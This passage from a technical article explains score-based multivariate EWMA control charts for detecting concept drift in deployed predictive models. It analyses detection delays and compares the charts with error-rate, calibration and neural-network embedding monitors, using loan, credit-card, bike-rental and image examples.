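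$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \le E[M_N] \le E[N] = \mathrm{ARL}$$

To detect a rise in the loan model's default rate from 5% to 8%, for example, let the factor $L_n$ be 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 after a default and 0.92/0.95 = 0.968 after a repayment. At a default rate of 5%, the expected factor is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, and at any lower rate it is less than 1. An alarm threshold of 1,000 therefore guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000. The loans need not be independent, as long as the chance of default, given all earlier outcomes, never exceeds 5%.

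Shin and colleagues applied the method to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that every margin was below 80 points and that the average margin before the change was at most −1. With a guaranteed ARL of 1,000 games, the chart signalled in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

The guarantee still depends on a correct description of the stable state. If the true stable default rate is 5.5%, the expected factor is 1.003, which is above 1, so the guarantee no longer holds. The lender could allow for estimation error by treating any rate up to 6% as stable, but the chart would then detect changes more slowly. After a rise to 8%, the logarithm of a bet grows by an average of 0.0081 per loan with a 5% baseline and 0.0032 with a 6% baseline, so a single bet would need about two and a half times as many loans to reach the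 threshold. A chart for score vectors would need a similar allowance, because estimation error gives their mean a small offset even in stable data.

Shin and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the average detection delay. For the 5% baseline and independent loans after the change, the bound is about 1,140 loans. The actual delay should be much shorter, because the bound counts only the bet placed right after the change. If the size of the change is unknown, the chart must spread its stakes over several possible sizes, which adds some delay. A threshold of 1/α can be far too high for the CUSUM version, which uses only the most successful bet rather than the sum of all bets.

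A stronger guarantee would limit the probability that the chart ever gives a false alarm to at most α. The stakes must then add up to no more than one unit over all time, so later bets have to be tiny. If the stake on case j is 1/(j(j + 1)), for example, a bet placed after 10,000 loans starts at about one hundred-millionth of a unit. In the loan example, that bet would take roughly 2,300 loans after the change just to grow to one unit. The delay gets longer the later the change occurs, which makes this guarantee a poor fit for a model that stays in use for years.

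## How quickly is a shift detected?

The detection delay depends mainly on the size of the shift, the smoothing parameter λ, the control limit and the number of monitored parameters. In the running example, it is about 60 cases. Choi and Lee note that dependence on four such quantities makes printed tables impractical for multivariate charts, and offer a simulation program instead. A short calculation gives a first estimate for the score-based chart.

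### Measuring the size of a shift

Let $\mu_1$ be the change in the mean score vector. The shift size is its squared distance from zero, scaled by the covariance matrix of the scores:

$$\delta^2 = \mu_1^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1$$

Multiplying every score vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ leaves T² unchanged but makes the components uncorrelated, with equal variances. Stable scores then vary equally in all directions, so the speed of detection depends only on the length of the transformed shift vector. Lowry and colleagues found that the average run length (ARL) of their chart depends on the mean and covariance only through this length.

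For a small change Δθ in the parameters of a correct model, the mean score moves by about IΔθ, where I is the Fisher information. Since I is also the covariance matrix of the scores,

$$\delta^2 \approx (I\Delta\theta)^{T} I^{-1} (I\Delta\theta) = \Delta\theta^{T} I\, \Delta\theta$$

This number also measures how outdated the model has become. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D is the average log-likelihood per case that the old model loses compared with the new relationship:

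$$D = E_{\theta_1}\left[\log P(Y|X;\theta_1) - \log P(Y|X;\theta_0)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{T} I\, \Delta\theta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2$$

The approximation holds because the expected log-likelihood has zero slope at its peak $\theta_1$ and a curvature of about −I. For example, if the default rate in the one-parameter loan model rises from 5% to 8%, δ² is 0.019 and 2D is 0.016. The chart is therefore quickest to detect the changes that most reduce the model's likelihood.

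### The delay in the running example

After observation 200, when half of the cases switch to y = 3 + 12x, the mean line becomes y = 4 + 14x, so Δθ = (−1, −2). The Fisher information is the identity matrix divided by the noise variance of 16, which gives

$$\delta^2 = \frac{(-1)^2 + (-2)^2}{16} = \frac{5}{16} = 0.3125$$

The prediction errors give the same number. After the change, the old line has a mean squared error of 26 and the best new line has 21. The difference of 5 is 5/16 of the original noise variance.

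After k shifted cases, the expected MEWMA has moved a fraction $1 - 0.99^k$ of the way to the new mean score. Without noise, T² would reach the limit of 0.076 when

$$(1 - 0.99^k)^2 \times 0.3125 = 0.076$$

The solution is k ≈ 68, but this leaves out noise, which alone contributes 0.011 to T² on average. The shift therefore has to contribute only the remaining 0.065, which takes about 61 cases.

Wu and Apley show a typical run in which the chart signals at observation 258, the 58th after the change. They do not calculate an expected delay, so the estimate of 61 observations is an independent check on their result. The mixture of two lines also makes the scores more variable after the change, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 58. The exact match is partly luck, because delays in individual runs should vary by around 30 observations.

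Smoothing makes detection much faster. If single scores were normally distributed, an unsmoothed T² chart with the same ARL of about 10,000 would take roughly 3,500 cases to detect this shift.

### Choosing λ

A larger λ lets the average move faster but also makes it noisier, which raises the control limit. The table repeats the calculation for three values of λ and for a shift half as large, Δθ = (−0.5, −1), which divides δ² by four. Each entry is the number of shifted cases before the expected T², including noise, reaches the limit for a pointwise false-alarm rate of 0.001.

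| λ | Control limit | Original shift, δ² = 0.3125 | Half the shift, δ² = 0.078 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.002 | 0.021 | 136 | 323 |
| 0.01 | 0.076 | 61 | 244 |
| 0.02 | 0.146 | 50 | never |

The chart detects the original shift sooner with λ = 0.02 than with λ = 0.01. If the shift is half as large, however, the expected T² with λ = 0.02 settles at 0.099, about two thirds of the limit. The chart then signals only when noise pushes T² over the limit.

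That happens fairly often. A rough calculation that accounts for the noise as well as the mean gives an average delay of a little under 200 cases for the smaller shift, with both λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.02. The larger λ doesn't seem to increase the delay, but the comparison favors it because its ARL is shorter at the same pointwise rate.

Wu and Apley chose λ = 0.01 by five-fold cross-validation. Stable training data contain no shift, so cross-validation on them is not enough to determine which λ detects a shift soonest. The operator can do better by starting with the smallest shift that would justify updating the model, calculating its δ², and then simulating the detection delay for several values of λ with the ARL held fixed.

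For the loan model, a lender might want a much longer memory, which means a smaller λ. Suppose the lender has 10,000 training loans and the default rate rises from 5% to 8%. With λ = 0.01, the expected T² settles at 0.024, less than half the limit of 0.056. With λ = 0.001, the limit falls to 0.0065, and the expected T² reaches it after about 820 loans. Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.001 for their credit-card data.

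### Published comparisons with an unsmoothed chart

Studies of manufacturing usually consider larger shifts and therefore larger values of λ. Huh's master's thesis, *Multivariate EWMA Control Chart and Application to a Semiconductor Manufacturing Process* (2010), calculates run lengths for normally distributed data with a known covariance matrix. With four variables, λ = 0.1 and a stable ARL of 500, the MEWMA chart takes 51.7 observations on average to detect a shift of δ = 0.5. An unsmoothed T² chart with the same stable ARL takes about 330, based on the noncentral chi-squared distribution.

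The MEWMA chart's advantage disappears for large shifts. In Huh's comparison at a stable ARL of 200, with λ = 0.1, it was faster up to about δ = 1.5, and beyond that the unsmoothed chart was as fast or slightly faster. At δ = 1.5, δ² is 2.25, seven times its value in the running example. In a regression with normal noise, the outdated model's mean squared error would then be more than three times the noise variance. Drift that severe is usually easy to notice, so the chart is most useful for smaller shifts, where smoothing helps.

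Huh also varied the time of the change. The thesis reports an "effective ARL", which is the average run length minus the time of the change. This average includes charts that had already given a false alarm before the change, and their negative delays lower it. The last column below excludes those charts, using Huh's run-length probabilities, and counts the first shifted observation as 1.

| First shifted observation | Charts with an earlier false alarm | Huh's effective ARL | Average delay of the other charts |
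|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 43.6 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 16.6% | 33.1 | 49.9 |

The effective average run length (ARL) falls by a third, but the delay hardly changes. The same flaw affects Huh's advice on λ. For two variables and a stable ARL of 200, the best λ rises from 0.14 to 0.26 as the change moves from observation 1 to observation 200. Signals before the change improve a chart's score, so the choice of 0.26 reflects false alarms as well as fast detection.

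### Where the average starts

The first row of the table gives the zero-state delay, which assumes that the MEWMA is at its reference mean when the change occurs. A steady-state delay assumes that the chart has been running for a long time, so the MEWMA could be anywhere inside the limit. Knoth (2018), in *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, distinguishes two versions of the steady-state delay. The conditional version considers only charts that have not yet signalled, as in the table's last column. The cyclical version restarts the chart after each false alarm.

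Knoth warns that zero-state figures can mislead, because nobody knows where the average will be when a change happens. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) also favors reporting the conditional steady-state figure, since the average delay of most conventional charts soon settles at that value. Huh reports the same delay of 49.9 for changes at observations 50 and 100, which is consistent with this.

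The distinction matters more for Wu and Apley's chart, because its control limit starts low and rises with the variance of the MEWMA. If the drift in the running example began with the first case, the expected T² would cross the limit after about 39 cases instead of 61. With a constant limit of 0.076, it would take about 63 cases. A test that always introduces drift at the start would therefore make the chart look faster than it is in long-term use.

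The starting point also varies from run to run. In the running example, the delay falls from about 60 cases to 33 if the MEWMA happens to lie two of its standard deviations from the reference mean in the direction of the shift. If it lies equally far in the opposite direction, it must first move back, and the delay rises to about 84. If it lies just inside the limit on that side, the delay is about 101. Statisticians call this slow response from a bad starting point inertia.

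Inertia is most wasteful when the shift is very large. For δ = 5, the MEWMA with λ = 0.01 needs about 6 cases to detect the shift if it starts at zero and 11 if it starts at the worst point. An unsmoothed T² chart would detect it on the first case about nine times in ten. Lowry and colleagues therefore recommend always running an unsmoothed chart alongside a MEWMA. In *Designing a multivariate EWMA control chart*, Prabhu and Runger (1997) account for inertia by basing their design advice on worst-case delays as well as zero-state and steady-state ones.

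The advice to add an unsmoothed chart does not apply to every predictive model. In the one-parameter loan model, a single default has a scaled squared distance of 19 and a repayment has 0.05, so an unsmoothed chart would signal at every default or at none, depending on its limit. For rare yes-or-no outcomes, a second MEWMA with a larger λ is a more sensible addition.

### Dilution by unaffected parameters

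Every monitored parameter adds noise to T², even one that has not changed, so the control limit has to rise while δ² stays the same. In Knoth's calculations for λ = 0.1 and a stable ARL of 200, the limit rises from 8.63 with two variables to 22.66 with ten. Both limits are for a statistic that divides by the variance of the MEWMA itself.

The next table adds unaffected parameters to the running example. It keeps λ = 0.01, 2,000 training cases and δ² = 0.3125, and assumes an accurate covariance matrix.

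| Monitored parameters | Control limit | Average T² from noise alone | Cases until expected T² reaches the limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.011 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.163 | 0.055 | 88 |
| 33 | 0.353 | 0.182 | 134 |
| 100 | 0.826 | 0.553 | 272 |

The delay grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. It depends on the gap between the limit and the average noise, which for many parameters grows roughly in proportion to the square root of their number. With 100 parameters, the shift must contribute 0.273, close to its maximum of 0.3125, so if the shift were slightly smaller, the expected T² would never reach the limit.

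Wu and Apley point out that the chart can detect drift that affects only some of the inputs, because T² combines deviations in all the parameters. The chart's power depends on how strongly the affected inputs influence the likelihood. If an input rarely matters to the outcome, its effect can change completely and δ² can still be small.

Monitoring fewer parameters reduces the noise but can also discard part of the signal. Take the earlier regression with two inputs that have a correlation of 0.5, and let the first coefficient rise by 0.2. The full shift size is 0.04. A chart of the first score component alone keeps all of it, since

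$$\frac{(I_{11}\,\Delta\theta_1)^2}{I_{11}} = I_{11}\,\Delta\theta_1^2 = 0.04$$

A chart of the second component alone has a shift size of only 0.01. An operator who knows which parameter is likely to change can therefore benefit from charting that parameter's score separately. Without that knowledge, a chart of all the parameters is safer.

### Gradual drift

Many relationships change slowly. Suppose the mean score moves away from zero by the same amount c with every case. After t cases, the expected MEWMA is

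$$E[z_t] = c\left[t - \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\left(1-(1-\lambda)^t\right)\right]$$

Once t is large, the average lags behind the true mean by (1 − λ)/λ cases, which is 99 for λ = 0.01. If the shift in the running example built up evenly over 1,000 cases, the expected T² would reach the limit after about 556 cases. Noise would often trigger the alarm earlier, because T² would stay close to the limit for a long time.

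Most of this delay occurs because the drift grows gradually, not because the chart is slow. Even if the average had no lag, the shift would take about 457 cases to become large enough to stand out at this noise level. The outdated model does little harm during the first few hundred cases, so counting cases since the drift began understates the chart's performance. A fairer measure is the harm done before the alarm, in lost log-likelihood, which is approximately the sum of δ²/2 over the cases between the start of the drift and the alarm.

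### Waiting for outcomes

All these delays are measured in cases with known outcomes. For many models, the wait for the outcome is longer than the chart's delay. In the credit-card data of Zhang and colleagues, the outcome is whether a customer defaults within nine months of opening an account. They enter a defaulting customer on the day of the default, but must wait the full nine months to enter one who keeps paying.

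About 1,000 customers enter the data each week, so the 820 cases calculated for the loan model would arrive in less than a week. In nine months, or about 39 weeks, the lender would score about 39,000 more applicants. Halving the chart's delay would save a few days at most.

The delay is not always the full nine months. If a recession pushes existing customers into default, those defaults enter the chart straight away. If the change affects only new applicants, the first evidence comes from those who default soon after opening an account, and the complete data arrive nine months later. To detect drift sooner, a lender could monitor a second model that predicts an earlier outcome, such as a missed payment within three months. However, this would detect drift in the earlier outcome, which may not change in the same way as defaults.

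## How does the chart compare with other ways of watching a deployed model?

Most established drift detectors track how often a model is wrong. They are simpler than a score-based chart and work with any classifier, but they miss some drifts and are slow to find others. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the score-based chart nearly always signalled sooner than a chart of errors, often in less than half the time. Other monitors compare predicted probabilities with outcomes. Some use only a neural network's internal values, so they don't need outcomes.

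### Detectors that count errors

DDM, the drift detection method, keeps a running error rate over all cases and signals when this rate climbs well above its lowest value so far. EDDM, the early drift detection method, counts the cases between one error and the next and signals when these gaps shrink. ECDD applies an EWMA to the errors. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, set $X_t$ to 1 if the model classifies case t wrongly and to 0 if it is right. They raise an alarm when the EWMA of these values, $Z_t$, is high enough:

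$$Z_t > \hat p_t + L\,\sqrt{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)\,\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]}$$

Here $\hat p_t$ is the plain average of all errors so far. It reacts more slowly than $Z_t$, so it serves as an estimate of the error rate before any change. The square root is the standard deviation of $Z_t$, and the chart raises an alarm when $Z_t$ is more than L standard deviations above $\hat p_t$. With λ = 0.2, an error rate of 10% and L = 3.4, the alarm level is 0.44. If $Z_t$ starts at 0.10, three errors in a row raise it above that level.

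ECDD was designed to control false alarms, which most earlier detectors did not allow. Suppose a detector reports five changes in 500 cases. All five could be false if it gives a false alarm every 100 cases on average, but most are probably real if it gives one only every 5,000 cases. Ross and colleagues therefore choose L by simulation to give a desired ARL. Because L also depends on the error rate, they summarise the results for each ARL in a formula that gives L from the error rate.

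The printed ECDD formula for an ARL of 1,000 appears to be wrong. At an error rate of 10%, it gives L = 1.9, while the formula for an ARL of 100 gives L = 2.2, and a longer ARL needs a higher limit. Anyone who uses ECDD should check L by simulation.

Error rates can also rise without concept drift. Suppose a correct model misclassifies 5% of easy cases and 40% of borderline ones. If borderline cases grow from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 12% to 22.5%, while the mean score stays at zero.

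### Drift that leaves the error rate unchanged

Suppose a model predicts whether customers will renew a contract. Half of them belong to group A and renew 80% of the time, while the other half belong to group B and renew 20% of the time. The model predicts these probabilities correctly and classifies a customer as renewing if the probability is above 50%. Then renewals become more common in both groups:

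| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted chance of renewal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Classification | renews | leaves | |
| Error rate before the drift | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| True chance of renewal after the drift | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error rate after the drift | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Mean residual after the drift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The error rate stays at 20% because the improvement in group A cancels the deterioration in group B. But the mean residual has moved by 0.1 in both groups, which also moves the mean score. Each residual had a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the shift size is 0.1²/0.16 = 0.0625. With 2,000 training cases and λ = 0.002, the expected T² reaches its limit after about 380 cases.

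Retraining improves the probabilities in this example but not the error rate, because 0.9 and 0.3 lead to the same classifications as 0.8 and 0.2. The drift doesn't matter if the company only needs a yes-or-no prediction. But if it offers a discount to every customer whose chance of renewal is below 25%, the outdated model wastes discounts on all of group B.

Drift that leaves a model's error rate unchanged can still be worth detecting, because retraining would sometimes reduce the errors. Ross and colleagues overlook these cases when they argue that such drift is very rare and not very important to detect, since it does not affect classification performance. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a single input x follows a normal distribution, cut off at ±4. The chance of a positive outcome rises with x along a logistic curve that crosses 50% at x = 0, and the model predicts a positive outcome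 when x is above 0. The drift makes the curve twice as steep and moves its crossing point to 0.59. The old model is still wrong 22.2% of the time, because it makes more errors between 0 and 0.59 but fewer elsewhere. Moving its boundary to 0.59 would cut the error rate to about 11%.

In a similar example with two inputs, the error rate was 26% before and after the drift, and refitting reduced it to 15%. T² rose above its limit soon after the change, while an EWMA of the errors did not signal.

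Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation is almost as hard to detect. If the renewal rates move to 0.89 and 0.31 instead, the error rate rises to 21%. Scaled by its variance, this change in the errors has a shift size of 0.0006, about a hundredth of the scores' shift size of 0.063. Conversely, some drifts raise the error rate but leave the mean score unchanged.

### Credit-card defaults before the financial crisis

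Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of chart on data from a major financial company. The data cover 196,587 credit-card customers, of whom 3,536, or 1.8%, defaulted within nine months of opening an account. The researchers fitted a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 nodes. Both models use 10 inputs known at the time of application, such as an older risk score, a credit bureau's score, account balances and credit limits. The researchers trained and validated the models on data from 2003 to 2005, set the control limits using data from 2006, and monitored the models from January 2007 to August 2008 with λ = 0.001.

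Because defaults are rare, each one counts 7.5 times in the fitting, which raises their weighted share to around 10%. The scores and errors carry the same weights. A weighted logistic regression learns odds of default that are 7.5 times too high, but if its form is correct, the weighted scores still average zero for every kind of applicant. The weighting has the same effect as multiplying an applicant's ordinary score vector by

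$$\frac{7.5}{1 + 6.5\,p}$$

where p is the true chance of default. This factor is 6.7 for an applicant with a 1.8% chance of default and 3.3 for one with a 20% chance. T² ignores any factor common to all scores, so the net effect is to give high-risk applicants somewhat less influence.

The error chart also needs a cutoff to turn each predicted probability into a yes-or-no prediction. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1057, where the model classified defaulters and non-defaulters about equally well.

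For the logistic regression, the T² chart stayed above its limit from about March 2007. The error chart did not signal consistently until about January 2008, ten months later. The neural network gave very similar results. Zhang and colleagues also compare these dates with December 2007, after which the S&P 500 index lost more than half its value in 15 months. The T² chart signaled about nine months before that decline began.

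The ten-month gap between the charts is a more useful result than the nine-month warning, because both charts followed the same customers with the same smoothing parameter. The warning is measured against a stock market date, because nobody knows when the credit model became outdated, and the mortgage crisis had been building for some time.

Neither gap can establish a general lead time, because each comes from a single episode. The control limits are also uncertain, because a year of data with λ = 0.001 is equivalent to only about fifty independent values for estimating the average of T², as calculated earlier. If the drift was gradual, a slightly different limit could have moved either alarm by weeks or months. The word "consistently" also reflects hindsight, since an operator who saw T² cross its limit in March 2007 could not have known that it would stay above it.

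The nine-month outcome window also makes the dates harder to interpret. Defaulters enter the data earlier than other customers, so the March 2007 cases cover people who opened accounts between about June 2006 and March 2007.

This difference in timing can look like drift. Suppose the company suddenly starts to open 20% more accounts each month. New customers who default enter the data soon afterwards, but those who don't default enter only after nine months. By then, the share of defaults has climbed from 1.8% to about 2.2%, although nobody's risk has changed. A lender could avoid this by waiting nine months to enter every customer, but it would then learn of early defaults later.

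### Simulated drifts

In a simulation, the analyst knows exactly when the drift begins. Zhang and colleagues simulated four kinds of regression with ten inputs, using 10,000 cases for training and another 20,000 to set the control limits. The drift reduced some coefficients by a fixed percentage. They compared the chart with an EWMA of the errors for classification and an EWMA of the absolute errors for linear and Poisson regression.

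They adjusted the limits so that both charts had nearly the same median run length on stable data, which makes the detection delays comparable. For the regressions, they repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The table gives the median number of cases before an alarm, using the best of three values of λ for each chart.

| Model | Median run on stable data | Reduction in coefficients | Score-based chart | Error chart |
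|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic | 3,500 | 30% | 378 | 835 |
| Logistic | 3,500 | 70% | 75 | 177 |
| Multinomial, five classes | 5,500 | 50% | 246 | 929 |
| Multinomial, five classes | 5,500 | 90% | 97 | 316 |
| Linear | 1,200 | 10% | 247 | 899 |
| Linear | 1,200 | 50% | 19 | 27 |
| Poisson | 6,500 | 30% | 321 | 1,662 |
| Poisson | 6,500 | 70% | 116 | 228 |

The score-based chart was faster in every row, and in most of the models its advantage was larger for small drifts. In linear regression, this is because the mean score moves in proportion to the drift, while the increase in mean squared error is proportional to the square of the drift, so small drifts barely affect the errors. In this simulation, four coefficients start at 1 and the noise variance is 1. Reducing the coefficients by 10% gives a shift size of δ² = 0.04 in the scores. It raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.04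 and the mean absolute error by only 2%, which is a shift size of 0.0007 in the absolute errors. With a 50% reduction, the shift sizes are 1.0 for the scores and 0.30 for the absolute errors.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted neural networks to the logistic, multinomial and linear data, with 1,000 repetitions each. The score-based chart was again faster in all but two settings, both with linear data and the largest λ. In one, both charts took a median of 52 cases. In the other, the score-based chart took a median of 1,430 cases and the error chart 1,412. Both are longer than the stable median of about 1,200, so neither chart was detecting the drift.

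Some design choices favor the score-based chart. Zhang and colleagues chose values of λ so that about half of the T² values would exceed the limit after a drift, and used the same λ values for the error chart. In all four regressions, the error chart detected the smallest drift soonest with the smallest λ, so an even smaller value might have helped it further. The regressions also had the correct form, and every drift weakened part of the relationship instead of strengthening it. The choice of λ alone probably doesn't explain such large gaps, but all these comparisons, including the one on credit-card data, come from the people who devised the method, so a replication by others would be stronger evidence.

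### Bike rentals

A second example with real data shows how an analyst might use the score-based chart, but it does not include an error chart for comparison. The data are 82,093 hourly counts of bike rentals in the Washington area from 2010 to 2020, with 10 inputs that describe the time and the weather. Zhang and colleagues set λ = 0.01, which gives the chart a memory of about 100 hours, and imagined an analyst working in January 2018.

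The analyst first fits a linear regression to the data up to the end of 2017 and charts its scores over the same period. The chart shows clear drift, mostly because the system kept growing. The analyst then divides each count by a power of the average rentals over the previous year. The best power is 0.78. This raises the share of variance that the model explains over the period from 0.81 to 0.91. The first two years still look different, so the analyst drops them.

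The final model was trained on data from 2013 to 2016, and its control limit comes from 2017 data. In the new data, the relationship appears fairly stable until the middle of 2019. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the analyst might have decided to update the model by the end of that year. Over the monitored period, the revised model explained 0.88 of the variance, compared with 0.82 for a model of the original counts, so the chart helped improve the model before deployment. Nobody knows when in 2019 the relationship changed, so we can't tell from this example how quickly the chart detected the change.

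### Checking predicted probabilities against outcomes

A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. The calibration chart of Franck and colleagues needs only the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, so it also works with random forests, boosted trees and models bought from a vendor. It tests whether the true odds have departed from the predicted odds according to

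$$\frac{q}{1-q} = a\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{b}$$

where p is the predicted probability and q the true one. A calibrated model has a = b = 1. If a is 2, the true odds are twice the predicted odds. If b is below 1, the model is overconfident, and its predictions are too close to 0 and 1.

The operator chooses a departure worth detecting, such as a doubling of the odds (a = 2). For each case, the chart divides the outcome's probability under this departure by its probability under the original prediction, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a CUSUM. For an event with a predicted chance of 20%, the chart adds log(2/1.2) = 0.51 if the event happens and log(1/1.2) = −0.18 if it does not. In one simulation, the chart took an average of 37 cases to signal after the true odds had doubled, and 234 when nothing had changed.

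Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a network that distinguishes vehicles from animals in small photographs. Such networks are often badly calibrated from the start. In a version trained on all kinds of vehicles and animals, a stated confidence of 99% corresponded to a probability of about 66%, according to their fitted formula. They therefore recalibrate the predictions before monitoring begins.

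For the main test, they left birds and planes out of the training and recalibration data. The first 3,500 monitored images also had no birds or planes, but half of the images after that did. A chart designed to detect overconfidence signalled at the 33rd image after the change. Strictly speaking, this change is covariate shift rather than concept drift, because the correct label for a picture of a plane is "vehicle" both before and after it. The chart signals because the network's predictions are wrong for the new kinds of image.

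Whether a chart signals depends on which departure it is designed to detect. Of four charts run on the same images, the ones for higher odds and for overconfidence signalled, but those for lower odds and for underconfidence did not. An operator who doesn't know which departure to expect has to run several charts and either accept more false alarms or raise the charts' limits.

The calibration chart can detect the drift in the renewal example, because both groups renew more often than predicted. But it misses changes that cancel out among cases with the same prediction. Suppose the model predicts a 0.2 chance of renewal for two groups of equal size, and the true chance rises to 0.3 in one group and falls to 0.1 in the other. These customers still renew 20% of the time overall, so the model remains calibrated and its error rate stays at 20%. If the group is one of the model's inputs, the mean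 score for its coefficient moves, and the score-based chart can detect the drift.

Franck and colleagues consider score-based charts less practical for black-box models with hundreds or thousands of parameters. Charting only the last layer reduces the number of parameters, but the operator still needs to see inside the model. A compromise is possible because the formula above is itself a logistic regression, with log a as its intercept and b as its slope. Its score vector at a = b = 1 is

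$$(y - p)\left(1,\ \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

An operator could monitor this vector with T². The chart would need only predictions and outcomes, and it could detect shifts in a and b in either direction. It would still miss changes that cancel out among cases with the same prediction.

### Monitors that need no outcomes

Some monitoring methods don't need outcomes because they use only the way a neural network processes new inputs. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto, 2022) uses the network's embedding of each input, which is the vector of values in a hidden layer close to the output. The method compares each new embedding with those of a reference sample of training cases from the predicted class. A measure called data depth ranks the points from the centre of this sample outwards. The paper's chart signals if at most 5% of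 the reference points are at least as far out as the new one, so about 5% of ordinary cases should cause a signal.

The main test used a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 90% accuracy. Malinovskaya and colleagues then added 400 pictures of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, which belong to none of those classes. The table gives the results for one of the depth measures they recommend.

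| Reference images per class | Signals on ordinary test images | Signals on new kinds of image |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 47% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 39% | 86% |
| 4,000 | 31% | 78% |

The chart detects most of the new kinds of image, but its false-alarm rate is six to nine times the intended 5%. Many of the false alarms came from images the network had misclassified. With 4,000 reference images per class, the chart signalled for 83% of the misclassified images, which could be useful in itself, but also for 25% of the correctly classified ones.

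The likely reason is that the reference sample consists of the training images on which the network was most confident, so ordinary new images look unusual by comparison. Held-out images would make a fairer reference, for the same reason that they give a better control limit for T². The embedding also offered little advantage over the network's final output in this test. With 4,000 reference images per class, a simple distance based on the output signalled for 33% of ordinary images and 79% of images of new kinds.

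*Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (Ayers, Ramanan and Khan, 2025) presents a method that monitors the values of individual nodes throughout a network. The method sorts 500 values from a node into 30 bins and uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts with those from validation data. A node passes if more than half of its tests find no difference. The paper applies the method to three networks that recognise handwritten digits.

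Inverting the images, so that black became white, cut accuracy from around 90% to between 5% and 11%, and the share of nodes that passed fell below 1%. But on ordinary test images, only 60% to 77% of nodes passed, although each test should reject just 1% of the time. One probable cause is that the test treats the validation counts as exact, when they come from a sample of 500. This roughly doubles the average test statistic when nothing has changed.

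Inverting an image is covariate shift, despite the paper's title, because the image's correct label stays the same. Embeddings and node values, like predictions, depend only on the inputs, so monitoring them cannot detect concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged, however many cases the operator collects. The next table compares the monitors on three changes: the renewal example, the example with opposite changes in two groups, and a new mix of inputs to a correct model.

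| Monitor | Needs outcomes | Needs access to the model's internals | Both groups renew more | Opposite changes, same prediction | New mix of inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based T² | yes | yes | can detect | can detect | mean score stays at zero |
| Error rate | yes | no | misses | misses | may signal |
| Calibration | yes | no | can detect | misses | stays calibrated |
| Embeddings or node values | no | yes | misses | misses | can detect |

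A monitor that doesn't need outcomes is most useful while an operator waits for them. A lender could compare new applicants with past ones on the day they apply, up to nine months before their outcomes reach the T² chart. A signal would show that the model is now scoring people unlike those it was trained on, though not that the model is outdated. The lender could then follow these applicants' early payments more closely.

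## What can raise T² without concept drift, and what drift can it miss?

T² depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean, so a change in the inputs or the noise can raise it above the control limit while the model's predictions are still the best available. Some concept drift leaves the mean score at zero, so the chart can miss it. The chart can also mislead when cases depend on each other, or when the model's predictions affect the outcomes or determine which outcomes the operator sees.

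### Wider inputs and noisier outcomes

Covariate shift leaves a correct model's mean score at zero, but it can change the spread of the scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can raise T² and cause more false alarms.

Suppose the range of x in the running example doubles. Its variance rises from 1 to 4, which quadruples the variance of the slope's score, εx, but the chart still divides by the old covariance matrix. The wider range also magnifies the small offset in the mean score caused by estimation error. The table compares this change with a doubling of the noise variance.

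| Change | Mean score at the true line | Average T² | Time above the limit of 0.076 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.011 | 0.1% |
| Range of x doubles | (0, 0) | 0.034 | 12% |
| Noise variance doubles | (0, 0) | 0.021 | 3% |

Noisier outcomes are technically concept drift, because P(Y|X) has changed. Whether the alarm is false depends on what the model is for. If it predicts only the mean of Y, the alarm is false, because the fitted line predicts the mean as well as before and refitting would produce the same line. If it also predicts the 95th percentile, as the network of Chen and colleagues does, doubling the noise variance puts about 12% of outcomes above that prediction instead of 5%. The mean gradient then moves, and the alarm is correct.

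Zhang and colleagues recommend running component charts alongside T², each tracking one score component against an upper and a lower limit. They expect these charts to be more robust to a change in covariance, but in this example only the intercept's chart is. It would be unaffected when the range of x doubles, whereas the slope's chart, with the same false-alarm rate of 0.001, would be outside its limits about 14% of the time, slightly more than T². The main advantage of component charts is that an operator can see whether the variance or the mean has changed. A larger variance makes the average swing widely in both directions, whereas a new mean keeps it on one side. With λ = 0.01 each swing can last 100 cases or more, so the operator may need several hundred cases to tell the two apart.

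A quicker check is to recompute T² with the covariance matrix of recent scores. In the wide-range example, this would lower the share of time above the limit to about 0.3%. The operator can also chart the inputs separately. An alarm on that chart makes covariate shift a plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out concept drift, because both can happen at once.

### Covariate shift in an imperfect model

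If the model has the wrong form, covariate shift can move the mean score itself. Suppose the true relationship in the running example has always been slightly curved:

$$y = 5 + 16x + (x^2 - 1) + \varepsilon$$

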